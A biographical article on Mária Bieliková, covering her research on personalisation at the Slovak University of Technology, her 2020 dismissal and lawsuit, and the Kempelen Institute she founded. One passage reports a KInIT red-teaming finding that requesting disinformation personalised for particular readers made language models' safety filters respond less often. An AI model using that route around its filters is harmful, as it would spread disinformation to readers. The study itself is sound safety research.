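# Mária Bieliková: from professor at the Slovak University of Technology to founder of the Kempelen Institute

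## Education, research and students at the Slovak University of Technology, 1989 to 2015

Mária Bieliková is a Slovak computer scientist who works on recommender systems, modelling web users and trustworthy artificial intelligence. She spent about thirty years at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, where she became dean of the informatics faculty. She lost her job at the university in January 2020 and the same year founded the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent AI research institute. Several of the institute's senior researchers had been her doctoral students at the university.

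The Slovak University of Technology (STU) is a public university. Its computer scientists belonged to the electrical engineering faculty until 2003, when they split off to form the Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies (FIIT). Bieliková helped found the new faculty.

As a school-leaver, Bieliková wanted to work with people and considered studying psychology. According to ESET Science Award's *Mária Bieliková*, a profile for a Slovak research prize, she chose technical cybernetics, the engineering of control systems, at the electrical engineering faculty, and later switched to computer science there. Her master's thesis was about expert systems for diagnosing diseases in hens. An expert system is a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, such as "if the bird shows these symptoms, suspect this disease", and much applied AI took this form in the 1980s. She received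 her engineer's degree, the Slovak counterpart of a master's, in 1989 and signed her first contract with the university the same year.

Bieliková received her doctorate in 1995. In *Research Profile*, an old page on the faculty's website, she describes her earlier field as software development and configuration management, the task of tracking which versions of a program's parts belong together. In 2005, before she turned forty, she became a full professor, one of the youngest in Slovakia. On the same page she counts eight books and more than 200 papers. *Mária Bieliková*, her entry in the open computer science bibliography dblp, provides an independent count, and by 2025 it listed 60 journal articles and at least 192 conference papers. Most have co-authors, very often her own students.

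### Information overload and the user model

The web spread while Bieliková was a doctoral student, and she has worked on one of its problems, information overload, ever since. A catalogue or search may return thousands of items, but a person reads only a handful. Early websites showed everyone the same pages in the same order, whatever the reader already knew or wanted.

Personalisation means showing different people different things, and it works as a loop. The site records behaviour, such as pages opened, time spent on them and answers given. A program uses this record to compute a user model, a stored estimate of what the person knows, wants or is interested in. Another program uses the model to rank items or change the content of a page. The site then records the person's reaction and updates the estimate. Bieliková (2006), in *Personalizované webové systémy na podporu vzdelávania*,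 a talk in Brno on personalised web systems for education, drew these parts as separate boxes: a monitor, a user model, a model of the subject matter and a mechanism for adapting the output.

Recommender systems rank items in two classic ways. A content-based system picks items similar to those the person liked before. Collaborative filtering picks items liked by people with similar behaviour, so it needs no description of the items, but it has little data on new users.

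Someone must also measure whether the personalised version serves people better, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. Bieliková made this point years later when Martin Haraj interviewed her for a series on women in science. An algorithm optimises whatever function people choose for it. If they choose time spent on a social network, it will detect that people react more to vulgar and expressive posts. The measure for a university course is easier to defend, because it is whether students learn more, or learn the same amount in less time.

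Teaching was a convenient test bed because the users were already at the university. In *Web-Based Environment using Adapted Sequences of Programming Exercises*, Kostelník and Bieliková (2003) presented ALEA, a system that adapted the order of programming exercises to the learner. Radovan Kostelník had defended a master's thesis on a closely related subject under her supervision the year before. Other student theses also grew into joint papers and working systems throughout her years at the university.

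### ALEF, an adaptive textbook

The best documented of the teaching systems is ALEF, the Adaptive Learning Framework. It came from PeWe (Personalized Web), the research group that Bieliková led at FIIT from 2005 to 2020. In the 2010 conference paper *ALEF*, Šimko, Barla and Bieliková described its design and a course in the programming language Lisp that the team had built with it. They criticised existing learning platforms for giving every student the same static text and for keeping reading material and exercises in separate places.

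In ALEF, a course consists of explanations, questions and exercises, each divided into fragments such as a definition, a hint or a solution. Every piece is linked to concepts, such as recursion, and the concepts have weighted links to one another. This map of the subject is called the domain model. Creating it by hand is slow because even a small course needs hundreds or thousands of descriptions. Šimko tried to reduce this work in his doctoral project, *Automated Acquisition of Domain Model for Adaptive Collaborative Web-based Learning*, which Bieliková supervised. In his approach, software drafts the model by extracting terms and their relationships from the teaching texts through statistical and linguistic analysis, and a teacher corrects the draft.

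ALEF's user model has two layers. The lower layer records what a student did and to which piece of material. The upper layer stores what the software infers from those records, chiefly how well the student has mastered each concept. Suppose a student answers a question about recursion incorrectly. ALEF logs the answer in the lower layer and reduces its estimate for recursion in the upper one. The Content Recommender can then suggest an explanation or an exercise on recursion. It also leaves the hints in that exercise visible, but hides them from students whose estimated knowledge is above a set threshold. When the student tries again, ALEF logs the new answer and updates the estimate.

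Another component chooses test questions, and here the team used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The theory puts a student's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, b, on one scale. In its simplest form the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability equals difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is two units too easy, the chance is about 88%, and the teacher learns little from a correct answer. The information gained from one answer is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.105 in the second, so one well-matched question gives more information than two that are this easy. ALEF combined this matching of difficulty to ability with a choice of topic and the student's earlier answers.

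Students could also add tags and comments to the textbook, start discussion threads and write test questions for one another. ALEF could treat a tag as a sign of interest in the concepts linked to the page. Another component tracked scrolling and mouse movements and marked the passages that other readers had visited most.

FIIT used the Lisp course in its regular teaching of functional and logic programming, which Šimko and colleagues took as evidence that the ALEF framework was feasible. They claimed nothing more for ALEF itself, and their paper does not compare students with and without the adaptive parts. For evidence of a benefit, they pointed to an earlier system, on which Oto Vozár and Bieliková had tested adaptive question selection, and reported more efficient learning and better outcomes. The claim that ALEF's students learned more because of the personalisation therefore rests on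 results from a different system. Research elsewhere on adaptive quizzes is mixed, with some studies finding better results and others no clear gain.

ALEF's use is much better documented than its effect. More than 1,000 students used it over five years, or 1,735 counting students once for each course they took. *ALEF* (Bielikova, Simko and six colleagues, 2014) describes the system as a platform for collaborative learning. Šimko co-led its development.

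A follow-up project, which Bieliková headed from 2014 to 2016, connected ALEF with a mobile version and with PopCorm, a tool for solving tasks in small groups. The official grant record, Portál VŠ's *Virtuálne softvérové laboratórium pre kolaboratívne riešenie úloh pri vzdelávaní*, lists 305 questions with worked answers, 675 interactive questions and exercises, and 59 collaborative tasks, for a public grant of €44,488. The grant was small for teaching material that more than 1,000 students used before the project ended.

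Srba and Bieliková (2015) proposed a method for deciding who should work together in PopCorm by repeatedly forming short-lived groups. After each task, the software evaluates how well the group collaborated and uses the result to compose the next groups. They based the method on Group Technology, a manufacturing approach in which planners sort parts and machines into families that go well together.

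Most of these techniques are now dated, but item response theory is still in use. Apró and Tajti (2025), in *An adaptive testing system for programming proficiency using Item Response Theory*, used it to test university students in five languages, including Python and SQL. The hand-made map of concepts is less useful now that neural networks can learn representations of users and items directly from data. ALEF also had to choose among items that a teacher or student had already written, while a language model can write a new explanation or exercise on request. Bieliková's own work has also moved towards language models. Brno University of Technology's page for her as an external collaborator, *prof. Ing. Mária Bieliková, Ph.D*, includes two publications from 2026 on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a large language model by training only a small number of its parameters.

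### PeWe and the eye-tracking laboratory

Training students was as much a part of the PeWe research group's work as research. The group held its fifteenth workshop in March 2014 and its seventeenth in April 2015, so about two a year, and published the students' short papers from them. Both undergraduates and doctoral candidates presented at the workshops, and the doctoral candidates also supervised undergraduates.

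Ivan Srba defended a bachelor's thesis under Bieliková in 2010 and a master's thesis in 2012. The master's thesis, on collaborative learning in dynamic groups, led to the 2015 paper. Srba's doctorate, completed in 2016, was on websites where people answer each other's questions, and Srba and Bieliková built one, Askalot, for the university. While a doctoral student, Srba supervised Adrián Huňa's bachelor's project on how such sites should calculate a user's reputation. Huňa presented the work at the faculty's student conference in 2015, and in 2016 Huňa, Srba and Bieliková published a paper on it at an international conference.

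From 2015 to 2020, while she was also dean, Bieliková directed a second unit at STU, the User eXperience and Interaction research centre (UXI). It addressed a weakness in the first step of the personalisation loop. A log of clicks does not show whether a reader saw an article and rejected it or never noticed it. An eye tracker, a camera that follows the reader's gaze, often does. Her *Selected publications* list on the faculty's website includes two papers from those years on running studies with many eye trackers at once, so that a group could take part together.

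The team used the equipment to study how people look at recommended items, how programmers read code and how social media users read false news. Pupils widen with mental effort, which makes their size a promising signal for a user model, but they also respond to the brightness of the screen. Tomáš Juhaniak, then a student, worked with Bieliková and three colleagues on a 2016 paper about removing the effect of brightness so that the rest of the signal could be used. Michal Hucko's 2019 master's thesis dealt with detecting confusion in users of a web application, and in 2020 Hucko, Róbert Móro and Bieliková published a dataset of mouse and eye movements for this purpose.

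### Competitions, theses and later careers

Bieliková also coached student teams. According to her KInIT staff page, *Maria Bielikova*, FIIT's teams reached the top ten three times between 2000 and 2006 in the design competition of the IEEE Computer Society, an international engineers' association, and went to the finals in Washington. They also reached the world finals of the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's student contest, in the software design category four years running, in Seoul (2007), Paris (2008), Cairo (2009) and Warsaw (2010). In 2009 she started a faculty contest for team projects and coordinated it until 2020.

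On the same page she lists 19 doctoral students who defended their dissertations, the first in 2004 and the last in 2017, and more than 90 bachelor's and 70 master's theses. Four of the doctoral students won a Rector's Award. One of them, Michal Tvarožek, also took second place in the grand finals of an international student research competition in 2010. Bieliková writes that she had some luck in supervising most of the faculty's best students, so their later success may not be due to her supervision alone.

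The page is her own account and doesn't date the jobs it lists for these people, so some may be out of date. It lists two of the 19, Michal Barla and Tomáš Kramár, as co-founders of Luigi's Box, a company that sells search and product recommendation to online shops. Their dissertations were closely related to the company's work. Barla's was about modelling users from their social ties, and Kramár's was about adapting search results to the searcher's context. A third, Ondrej Kaššák, who studied short-term changes in the behaviour of website visitors, joined the company as a data scientist.

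Two of the former students work at STU, Valentino Vranić as an associate professor and Eduard Kuric as an assistant professor. Kuric also founded UX Tweak, which makes tools for usability research. Márius Šajgalík went to Google in Zurich, and most of the others took software and data jobs in industry. Six went to work with Bieliková again at KInIT: Michal Kompan as scientific director, Jakub Šimko and Marián Šimko as team leads, Róbert Móro and Ivan Srba as senior researchers, and Jakub Ševcech as a research consultant who is also a senior data scientist at the reinsurer Swiss Re.

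## Dean, election defeat, dismissal and lawsuit, 2015 to 2026

The staff and students of each faculty at a Slovak public university elect an academic senate. The senate votes on a candidate for dean, and the rector, who heads the university, appoints the winner for four years. According to FIIT STU, the dean answers to the senate for the job in general, and to the rector for the faculty's finances and for acts in the university's name. The rector needs the senate's consent to remove a dean for seriously harming the university or the faculty. A senate majority therefore has considerable influence over who is dean, and much of the dispute at FIIT was about senate elections.

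### Four years as dean

Bieliková became dean in December 2015, after ten years as a vice-dean, first at the electrical engineering faculty and then at FIIT. The fullest account of her term is her own election programme, *Volebný program kandidátky na dekana FIIT STU na roky 2019-2023*, which combined a record of results with her plans for a second term. The success rate in the first year of bachelor's study rose from 63% in 2015 to 71% in 2018, and the number of students per teacher fell from 27 to 24. Academics' pay rose by an average of 25% in three years. The faculty published about 11 papers a year in journals with an impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal, compared with six a year before she took office.

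She also brought in more money from companies. A new partnership programme attracted 11 firms in its first year and 14 in its second, and industry's share of the faculty's budget rose from 4% to 8%. Spending on extraordinary scholarships, which are one-off payments to students, grew by 62%. The accusations of 2020 were about company contracts and the scholarships that the faculty paid out of them.

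Election programmes present their figures favourably, but this one also lists failures. The faculty had too few doctoral students and staff, its institutes did not cooperate enough, and it had not yet won the international projects she wanted, despite seven applications to Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. For 2019 to 2023 she proposed a budget that students and staff would help allocate, more working space for students, selected courses in English, new forms of teaching, a fund to reward quality and a financial reserve.

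Her only rival was Ivan Kotuliak, another professor at the faculty. In *Program kandidáta na dekana*, he promised an internationally recognised research faculty, with one day a week for research alone, a fair pay system and higher stipends for doctoral students. Little in the two programmes suggested the dispute that would follow. The candidates presented themselves to the faculty on 28 May 2019, as FIIT STU (2019) had scheduled. Kotuliak won the vote on 5 June 2019, according to FIIT STU's *Správa volebnej komisie* (2019).

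Bieliková served out her term. Kotuliak took office in early December 2019, although the election commission gave his term as 2020 to 2023. FIIT STU's *Zápisnica č. 1/2019 z porady Vedenia FIIT* (2019) records the first management meeting under him on 3 December. His second term began on 2 December 2023, so the first almost certainly began on 2 December 2019.

### The dismissal of January 2020

After the vote, ten employees gave notice but then withdrew it, as Kotuliak recalled a year later in FIIT STU's *Stanovisko vedenia fakulty k výpovediam zamestnancov* (2020). By his account in a statement from FIIT STU (2020), members of the faculty senate who opposed him gave up their seats, and the senate stopped functioning. On 28 October 2019 the university's academic senate, which represents all the faculties, called new elections to the faculty senate and changed the election rules. Bieliková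 challenged both decisions in court, according to the university legal department's list of lawsuits, *Informácia o prebiehajúcich súdnych sporoch na STU* (Michalička, 2023).

Kotuliak also hired people before the election. Šimkovičová (2020) described the number of new employees only as "large" in *Top Slovak Faculty in staff crisis*, a report for Slovak public radio, and noted that each of them could vote for the faculty's senate. The rector later accused Kotuliak of breaking a written promise not to hire before the election. Kotuliak replied that both candidates had promised to recruit, and that Bieliková had hired six people herself while the senate was not functioning.

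In December 2019 someone filed an anonymous complaint about the faculty. On 9 January 2020 Kotuliak dismissed Bieliková from her professorship with immediate effect, under a clause of the Labour Code for serious breaches of work discipline. She was then a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. The Slovak Spectator (2020) reported that the investigation of the complaint was still open. The senate election was a week away, and Akademický senát STU's *Kandidátna listina na členov zamestnaneckej časti Akademického senátu* (2019) lists Bieliková as a candidate.

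Hajčáková (2020) reported in *Former dean who was fired* that a petition supporting Bieliková collected more than 1,500 signatures within 24 hours and that Czech universities also backed it. On 14 January she and Kotuliak met the rector, Miroslav Fikar, and the chairmen of the university's senate and board. They agreed that the dean would cancel the dismissal "to reduce tension" and that the university's controller, who carries out internal inspections, would examine the complaint. Kotuliak took the first legal steps the next day, according to a notice that marusincova (2020) posted on the faculty's website. The controller had begun examining the complaint by 21 January, according to FIIT STU's *Zápisnica č. 4/2020 z porady Vedenia FIIT* (2020).

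The agreement collapsed over the election. Staff voted on 16 January, but the election commission declared the vote invalid because the number of ballots returned did not match the number of people who had received one (Akademický senát STU, 2020). On 3 February Fikar read the university's senate a lawyer's opinion that the commission had exceeded its powers. Bieliková had commissioned the opinion, according to *Zápisnica č. 1/2020 AS STU* (Akademický senát STU, 2020). The election stayed invalid, and two of her colleagues, Peter Pištek and Jakub Šimko, challenged that decision in court.

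By then Bieliková had decided not to return. She told Hajčáková that the invalid election was "the last straw" and she could not go back to a dean who had told the media he would fire her again. In a statement to McCormick, in *A faculty in crisis at the Slovak University of Technology*, she added that the dean had dragged out the preparation of a new contract and refused to include a sentence about the independence of the investigation. She had also turned down an AI job at the rector's office because she would have had to resign her professorship to take it. The cancellation of the dismissal therefore had no effect, and the courts later had to rule on the notice of 9 January.

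### The strike and the departures

Thirty-one employees demanded Kotuliak's resignation at the end of January and threatened to strike from 17 February, the first day of the semester, according to The Slovak Spectator's *A heated situation at one of STU faculties* (2020). Kotuliak refused. At a meeting on 13 February, he announced that other teachers would replace the strikers for the whole semester, according to the minutes, FIIT STU's *Zápisnica č. 8/2020 z porady Vedenia FIIT* (2020). The minutes also contain an order to find new supervisors for Bieliková's students.

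The strikers mostly kept teaching. They stopped work from one to two in the afternoon on 17 February and called another stoppage for the same hour the next day, according to FIIT STU's *Zápisnica č. 9/2020 z porady Vedenia FIIT* (2020). By early March they were striking for one or two hours every day, and the faculty cut their pay in proportion. They suspended the strike when the pandemic arrived.

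Talks in the spring failed. Kotuliak said that the management had offered its opponents two posts as vice-deans, the chair of the faculty's senate and half of the staff seats, but that the talks broke down because the opponents insisted on the dismissal of four employees. He described the conflict as one between the faculty's two institutes and said that neither should place itself above the other. The opponents stressed that they could not work under this management and keep their moral integrity. FIIT STU's *Výsledky volieb do zamestnaneckej časti Akademického senátu* (2020) gives the results of another senate election, on 4 June, but four employees challenged these in court as well, and in July the faculty still had no working senate.

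Many fixed-term contracts were due to expire on 30 June. On 19 June FIIT STU (2020) announced that Kotuliak would extend most of them, including those of many strikers. Four days later 26 academics told students in an open letter that they were leaving. "Our opponent is persistently not playing fair," they wrote, as quoted in The Slovak Spectator's *Academic staff to leave FIIT STU over its dean's actions* (2020).

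The published counts of departures look contradictory mainly because they cover different people. The 26 are those who said they would leave, and McCormick divides them into eight whom the faculty dismissed and 18 who resigned. On the day of the letter, the personnel office had received only three resignations. By 1 July, FIIT STU (2020) counted six full-time employees whose contracts it would not renew and nine more who had chosen to leave. It separately listed four people on contracts for a tenth of full-time hours and two on parental leave, for a total of 21. Another four had announced their departure and then signed extensions. Including them brings the total to 25, the number Šimkovičová had reported a week earlier. The two sides probably had almost the same people in mind but disagreed about which of them to count as a loss to teaching.

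On 13 July, Kotuliak gave another count in a statement from FIIT STU (2020), saying that 15 of the 29 employees whose contracts expired on 30 June had left. This omits anyone who resigned from a contract that was not about to expire, so it understates the departures. McCormick probably overstates them by claiming that the faculty lost two thirds of its academic staff. Šimkovičová reports the loss of two thirds of the professors and associate professors, as does Dragu in *FIIT STU Dean survives no-confidence motion*. Kotuliak maintained that the faculty would still have about as many teachers and researchers as in January 2019. He had hired new people, so this could be true despite the losses, but new recruits do not easily replace professors. A Slovak degree programme needs senior academics to guarantee its quality, and the faculty now had two years to find new ones for a master's and a doctoral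 programme.

On 29 June the university's senate did not pass a vote of no confidence in Kotuliak. On 13 July Fikar asked it to approve Kotuliak's removal, because the faculty had no senate of its own to decide the matter. Akademický senát STU's *Zápisnica č. 7 z mimoriadneho zasadnutia Akademického senátu Slovenskej technickej univerzity* (2020) records a debate of more than five hours. Fikar cited the dismissal of Bieliková and the hiring before the election, which in his view had set off six months of damage to the university's name. The head of the senate's legislative committee asked which specific breaches the dean had committed, since the proposal did not name any. The deputy chairman read out a letter from 59 employees supporting Kotuliak, and a student then read one calling for his removal.

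In the secret ballot, 18 senators voted to remove Kotuliak, 13 voted against and three abstained. Kotuliak stayed because the motion needed 23 votes, a majority of all members rather than of the 34 present. On 26 October the same senate passed a resolution to remove Fikar as rector, which he challenged in court. Kotuliak won a second term in June 2022, according to FIIT STU's *Správa volebnej komisie* (2022).

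### The payments to students

The accusations against Bieliková concerned students who worked on company-funded research. The faculty signed contracts with the companies and rewarded the students with extraordinary scholarships. Critics could argue that if this work was a job, the faculty should have employed the students and paid them wages. Whether the work was a job also affects how the faculty books its costs and how much tax it owes on the companies' money.

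Kotuliak alleged that Bieliková had created a system that led to incorrect accounting and taxation and the illegal employment of students. He called the dismissal lawful and said a law firm had examined the grounds in detail beforehand. He also said the bursar, the university's head of finance, had later confirmed that the act in question took place.

Bieliková answered that all the audits had been positive, that the practice had started before she became dean and that other universities did the same. She said she had relied on the faculty's registrar, who controlled the accounting. She objected that Kotuliak had fired her without an official investigation and without telling her the details. She told McCormick that the bursar had never confirmed any mistakes and had only recommended a change as a precaution. McCormick could not reach the bursar in time.

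The faculty's own records partly support each side. In FIIT STU's *Zápisnica č. 11/2020 z porady Vedenia FIIT* (2020), the minutes of a meeting on 3 March, Kotuliak reported the bursar's opinion that the faculty should stop booking the scholarships in the old way and would have to pay additional tax on the companies' money. This goes further than Bieliková's word "precaution" suggests, though it is Kotuliak's summary of the opinion. He also reported that he had disputed the controller's findings, so he can hardly have wanted them. FIIT STU's *Zápisnica č. 19/2020 z porady Vedenia FIIT* (2020) shows that in April the faculty was deducting the cost of additional tax returns from its project funds. In June the rector proposed an order to remedy "shortcomings" found in the check of the complaint, but called it a formal matter, according to STU (2020).

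The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A faculty may owe tax on a practice even if it began before the dean took office and auditors have accepted it. The faculty would then have made a mistake, but this would not mean that the dean had seriously breached her duties as a professor. The legality of her dismissal depended on whether she had.

### The lawsuit

Bieliková sued to have the dismissal declared invalid. The Slovak Supreme Court's latest ruling (Najvyšší súd SR, 2026) recounts the whole case. The published text omits her name, but Michalička's list gives the same file number for her suit.

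The District Court Bratislava III decided in her favour on 28 March 2023, in its second judgment after the regional court had annulled the first. It declared the dismissal invalid and awarded her pay from January 2020 to January 2023, with interest. The judge found that the notice contained one concrete fact, that Bieliková as dean had signed contracts with companies on certain days. She had the authority to sign them, and signing them was part of a dean's office and not a professor's job, so it could not be a breach of discipline by a professor. She also could not have created the system, since the first two contracts, from 2015, predated her deanship.

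The court also considered an auditor's report on the university's 2017 accounts and the controller's record of 17 February 2020, which both indicated that the faculty had followed the law and the university's rules when it awarded the scholarships. Kotuliak's side had submitted an extract from a legal opinion, which the judge rejected as too general and as a search for any possible fault. Only the faculty, as the taxpayer, could have committed a tax offence. The dismissal was also invalid because the employer had not discussed it with the employees' representatives.

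The faculty appealed, and on 3 October 2024 the Regional Court in Bratislava rejected the suit without ruling on any of this. It held that Bieliková had sued the wrong party, the faculty, because under her contracts her employer was the university, which had also dismissed her. She objected that her first contract, from 1989, named a faculty as the employer, and that the dean had always acted as the employer in practice. The university had not treated the distinction very strictly either, since Michalička's list names STU itself as the defendant, with FIIT representing it.

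On 26 February 2026 three Supreme Court judges unanimously annulled the regional court's judgment and sent the case back. They found a breach of Bieliková's right to a fair trial because the case law had changed, but did not examine whether the regional court had applied the law correctly. Eight days before the regional court's judgment, the Supreme Court had accepted in another case that a university's internal rules can make a faculty an employer. The regional court did not question this principle and only denied that it applied to Bieliková. In March 2025 the Constitutional Court annulled that Supreme Court decision, holding that the Higher Education Act does not allow internal rules to do this. The Supreme Court then changed its position, and in September 2025 it turned down an appeal in a suit that the lower courts had stopped because the defendant, a faculty of Comenius University,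 could not be a party.

The regional court must now decide the faculty's appeal again in light of these rulings. It remains undecided whether Bieliková did anything wrong, and the new case law may be worse for her than the old. Under the earlier case law, she had to show that this particular faculty was her employer. If no faculty can be an employer, a suit against one may fail before a court considers the reasons for the dismissal. A new suit against the university would probably come too late, because the Labour Code gives employees two months to challenge a dismissal in court.

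## Founding and building the Kempelen Institute, 2020 to 2026

Bieliková planned the new institute in the weeks when her colleagues were leaving FIIT. As she tells it in KInIT's *Meet Mária Bieliková* (2025), a businesswoman had asked her why she didn't try to build the institute she kept talking about. On a late-night call early in July 2020, she and Andrej Danko, a friend and former colleague who had long lived in the United States, decided to write down how they imagined it, and the plan filled one page. KInIT's *What we do* identifies Danko as a senior director at the software company ServiceNow, so he is not the Slovak politician of the same name.

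Bieliková saw no chance of public money and turned to companies. Five agreed to pay for the institute's start: the antivirus maker ESET, Tatra banka, the biometrics company Innovatrics, the communications agency Seesame and the software company Softec. Richard Marko, ESET's chief executive, said on the institute's website that ESET lacked experts in Slovakia and wanted to reverse the brain drain.

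The founders announced their plan in August 2020. Bieliková had worried about how other academics would react, and was relieved when the president of the Slovak Academy of Sciences welcomed the plan the next day. The founders established the institute on 9 September 2020 and began work on 1 October, according to KInIT's *Annual report 2021* (2023). They had three days to hire 24 people and register them with the insurers. Innovatrics' *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an international private research lab* described the new institute as the work of former FIIT professors. By 2025 the original team made up about a fifth of the staff.

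### An institute between universities and companies

Bieliková and her former doctoral student Michal Kompan explained KInIT's model in *Kempelenov inštitút ako urýchľovač inovácií výskumného ekosystému* (Bieliková and Kompan, 2022). Germany has more than a hundred research institutes outside its universities that combine public and private money in different proportions. Slovakia had universities, the Academy of Sciences and company laboratories, but until 2020 it had no independent institute that did basic research with private money. KInIT copied the German model, above all that of DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence. KInIT is legally a non-profit association.

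KInIT's researchers form a joint team with a company, examine its data and build a prototype in small steps, so that the company learns to do such work itself. The institute does not sell finished products. For the software company Kros, for example, the researchers trained a model to predict which customers would cancel their subscriptions. Given one customer who left and one who stayed, the model assigns a higher risk to the one who left about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

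KInIT also needed a university partner to train doctoral students, and it chose Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic. The first seven students, chosen from 61 applicants from 22 countries, started in September 2021. KInIT kept some ties with STU, where its staff supervised more than 70 bachelor's and master's theses the same year.

Bieliková has said she built the institute outside the university because "some problems cannot be solved from the inside". She thinks Slovak public universities have many talented people, but that constraints, some of them historical, make change difficult. She and Kompan wrote more cautiously that the way these universities are governed may not be flexible enough. Neither account mentions her dismissal or the fight over the faculty's senate. That fight is good evidence for her view, since FIIT spent months without a working senate. But as dean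 she had doubled industry's share of the faculty's budget, so the university did allow some of the change she wanted.

### Income and staff

KInIT divides its income into basic funding (mainly donations), research grants and paid work for companies. The shares in the table come from KInIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and leave out gifts in kind, such as office space. The other figures come from each year's report.

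| Year | Basic funding | Grants | Industry | Costs | Researchers and engineers (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.6% | 0.6% | 7.8% | €1.4m | 21.2 |
| 2022 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | €1.7m | 24.7 |
| 2023 | 49.2% | 33.8% | 17.0% | €2.4m | 26.8 |
| 2024 | 40.5% | 41.2% | 18.3% | – | 36.7 |
| 2025 | 24.4% | 58.7% | 16.9% | – | 59.3 |

The costs for 2021 include gifts in kind, and the staff figure for that year is an average, while later staff figures are for December. KInIT's *Annual Report 2023* (2026) is the last with a total in euros. The growth rates in KInIT's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) do not help to estimate the 2024 total because they are inconsistent with each other. Given the shares in the table, the 102% rise in grant income implies that total income grew by about two thirds, but the 35% rise in industry income implies growth of only a quarter.

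If income roughly matched costs, the donors gave between €1.1 million and €1.3 million in each of the first three full years, and the share of basic funding fell because the rest of the budget grew. Counting managers and support staff, KInIT grew from 24 full-time equivalents at its founding to 96.75 at the end of 2025, when more than 120 people worked there.

Bieliková said in 2025 that KInIT raised nearly two thirds of its funding from sources other than its private donors. Grants and industry together provided 59.5% of its income in 2024, roughly in line with her statement, and 75.6% in 2025, well above it.

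Her other claim is that within two years KInIT rose from nothing to third place in Slovakia in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. KInIT's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) gives the same ranking, based on the amount of money won, but cites no source. The ranking is plausible for that date because the programme had started only in 2021, KInIT won five Horizon Europe grants in 2022, and a few grants could move a small institute far up a short list. A year later KInIT placed itself only in the top ten. It therefore probably did hold third place, but only briefly, and the ranking comes from KInIT itself.

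Bieliková attributes KInIT's success with grants to hard work, luck and the consultancy Civitta, which helped with the applications. She recalls that KInIT won all of its first projects, but its own reports show that about half of its European applications succeeded up to 2022, against an EU average of 13%. A 2021 bid for a centre of excellence evidently failed, since KInIT had to apply again.

### lorAI

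The second bid succeeded in 2024. The project, lorAI (Low Resource AI), began in March 2025 and will run for six years. It is KInIT's largest project so far and is funded by Horizon Europe's Teaming for Excellence scheme and Programme Slovakia, which distributes EU funds within the country. Teaming pairs an institute in a country where research is weaker with established institutes abroad. KInIT's partners are DFKI, the Greek research centre CERTH and the ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin.

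"Low resource" means having little data, few labelled examples or little computing power. All three are common in Slovakia. Slovak has far less text to learn from than English, and Slovak companies rarely have the budget of a large AI laboratory. A 2025 KInIT paper tested, in 11 languages, whether a language model can write the missing training data. With the best strategies, a smaller model trained on the generated data came within 5% of its results with real data in some settings. These strategies gave the language model examples in the target language and had it revise its own text.

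Much of lorAI's first year went into developing the institute rather than into research. The partners helped KInIT map its procedures and find gaps, and staff began exchange visits and wrote grant applications and papers together. The number of papers KInIT had accepted rose from 25 in 2024 to 56 in 2025, according to one part of the 2025 report, though another part gives 39. Either figure is a clear increase, but researchers had started much of that work before lorAI.

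### What the institute studies

Bieliková says she chose subjects in which the team was already competent, because starting from nothing would have meant hiring abroad at a cost of tens of millions of euros. The largest subject is text processing. In 2021 KInIT and the company Gerulata released SlovakBERT, the first large neural language model for Slovak. Much of the later work is on false information. One team built a collection of 472,097 social media posts in 22 languages for testing programs that detect machine-written text. Another searched for existing fact-checks of a claim across 47 languages, so that a fact-checker in Bratislava could find one already written in Spanish.

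Bieliková has studied personalisation for most of her career, and KInIT has also studied its misuse. In 2025 the institute's researchers asked language models to write disinformation articles for particular kinds of reader. Asking for personalisation made the models' safety filters respond less often, so it worked as a way around them.

The second subject is prediction for energy and the environment, such as how much electricity solar panels will supply tomorrow or how much a fleet of electric vans will need in the next 15 minutes. The third is the ethics of technology, under the philosopher Juraj Podroužek, who joined before the institute opened. His team also works with the engineers. In workshops with an electricity supplier, for example, KInIT researchers identified 19 ethical and social problems with software that infers from a household's meter which appliances are running.

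### The audit of YouTube

Outsiders cannot read YouTube's recommendation algorithm, so researchers study it through black-box audits, in which bots pose as users and the researchers record what the platform recommends. KInIT's team uses this method, as SAPIE, a Slovak technology association, outlines in its profile *KInIT*. Earlier audits had measured how quickly a user falls into a filter bubble, in which misinformation crowds out other recommendations. The KInIT team also studied how a user gets out. Its first paper on the question won the best paper award at RecSys 2021, the main conference on recommender systems. The full version, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2023), has eleven authors, with Ivan Srba first and Bieliková last.

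Each bot first watched videos that promoted a conspiracy theory and then videos that debunked it. The five topics were the attacks of 11 September 2001, the moon landings, the flat Earth, vaccines and chemtrails (supposed secret chemicals in aircraft trails). The team recorded the bots' search results, home pages and recommendations, which contained 17,405 different videos. People labelled 2,914 of them as promoting misinformation, debunking it or neutral. A program trained on these labels classified the rest with 82% accuracy.

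Bubbles formed in some situations but not all, and debunking videos could burst them, though the effect varied by topic. The misinformation dropped suddenly after the bots switched to debunking videos, which suggests that YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on what a user had just watched. The team found no significant improvement since a similar audit about a year and a half earlier, although YouTube had promised one.

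The general pattern is more reliable than small differences between topics, because at 82% accuracy the program would have mislabeled roughly 2,600 of the 14,491 videos it classified. Most people also don't watch only conspiracy videos and then only rebuttals, as the bots did, and someone who believes a theory may never choose to watch forty minutes of rebuttal.

KInIT's later work gives another reason for caution. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), a KInIT team tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok and often could not, because the platform and its content had changed and the original methods had flaws. The team reports that findings from one-off audits often held only for a short time. The YouTube results likewise describe the site when the bots visited it and are not a sound basis for judging it in 2026. To address this problem, KInIT's AI-Auditology project, which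 started in 2024, is building software to run audits repeatedly.

### Training on a few examples

When a model learns from little labelled data, its results depend heavily on chance. They vary with which examples it sees, the order it sees them in, and the starting values that the training program sets at random. These effects mostly even out over a million examples, but with only 50, the same method can look excellent in one run and poor in the next.

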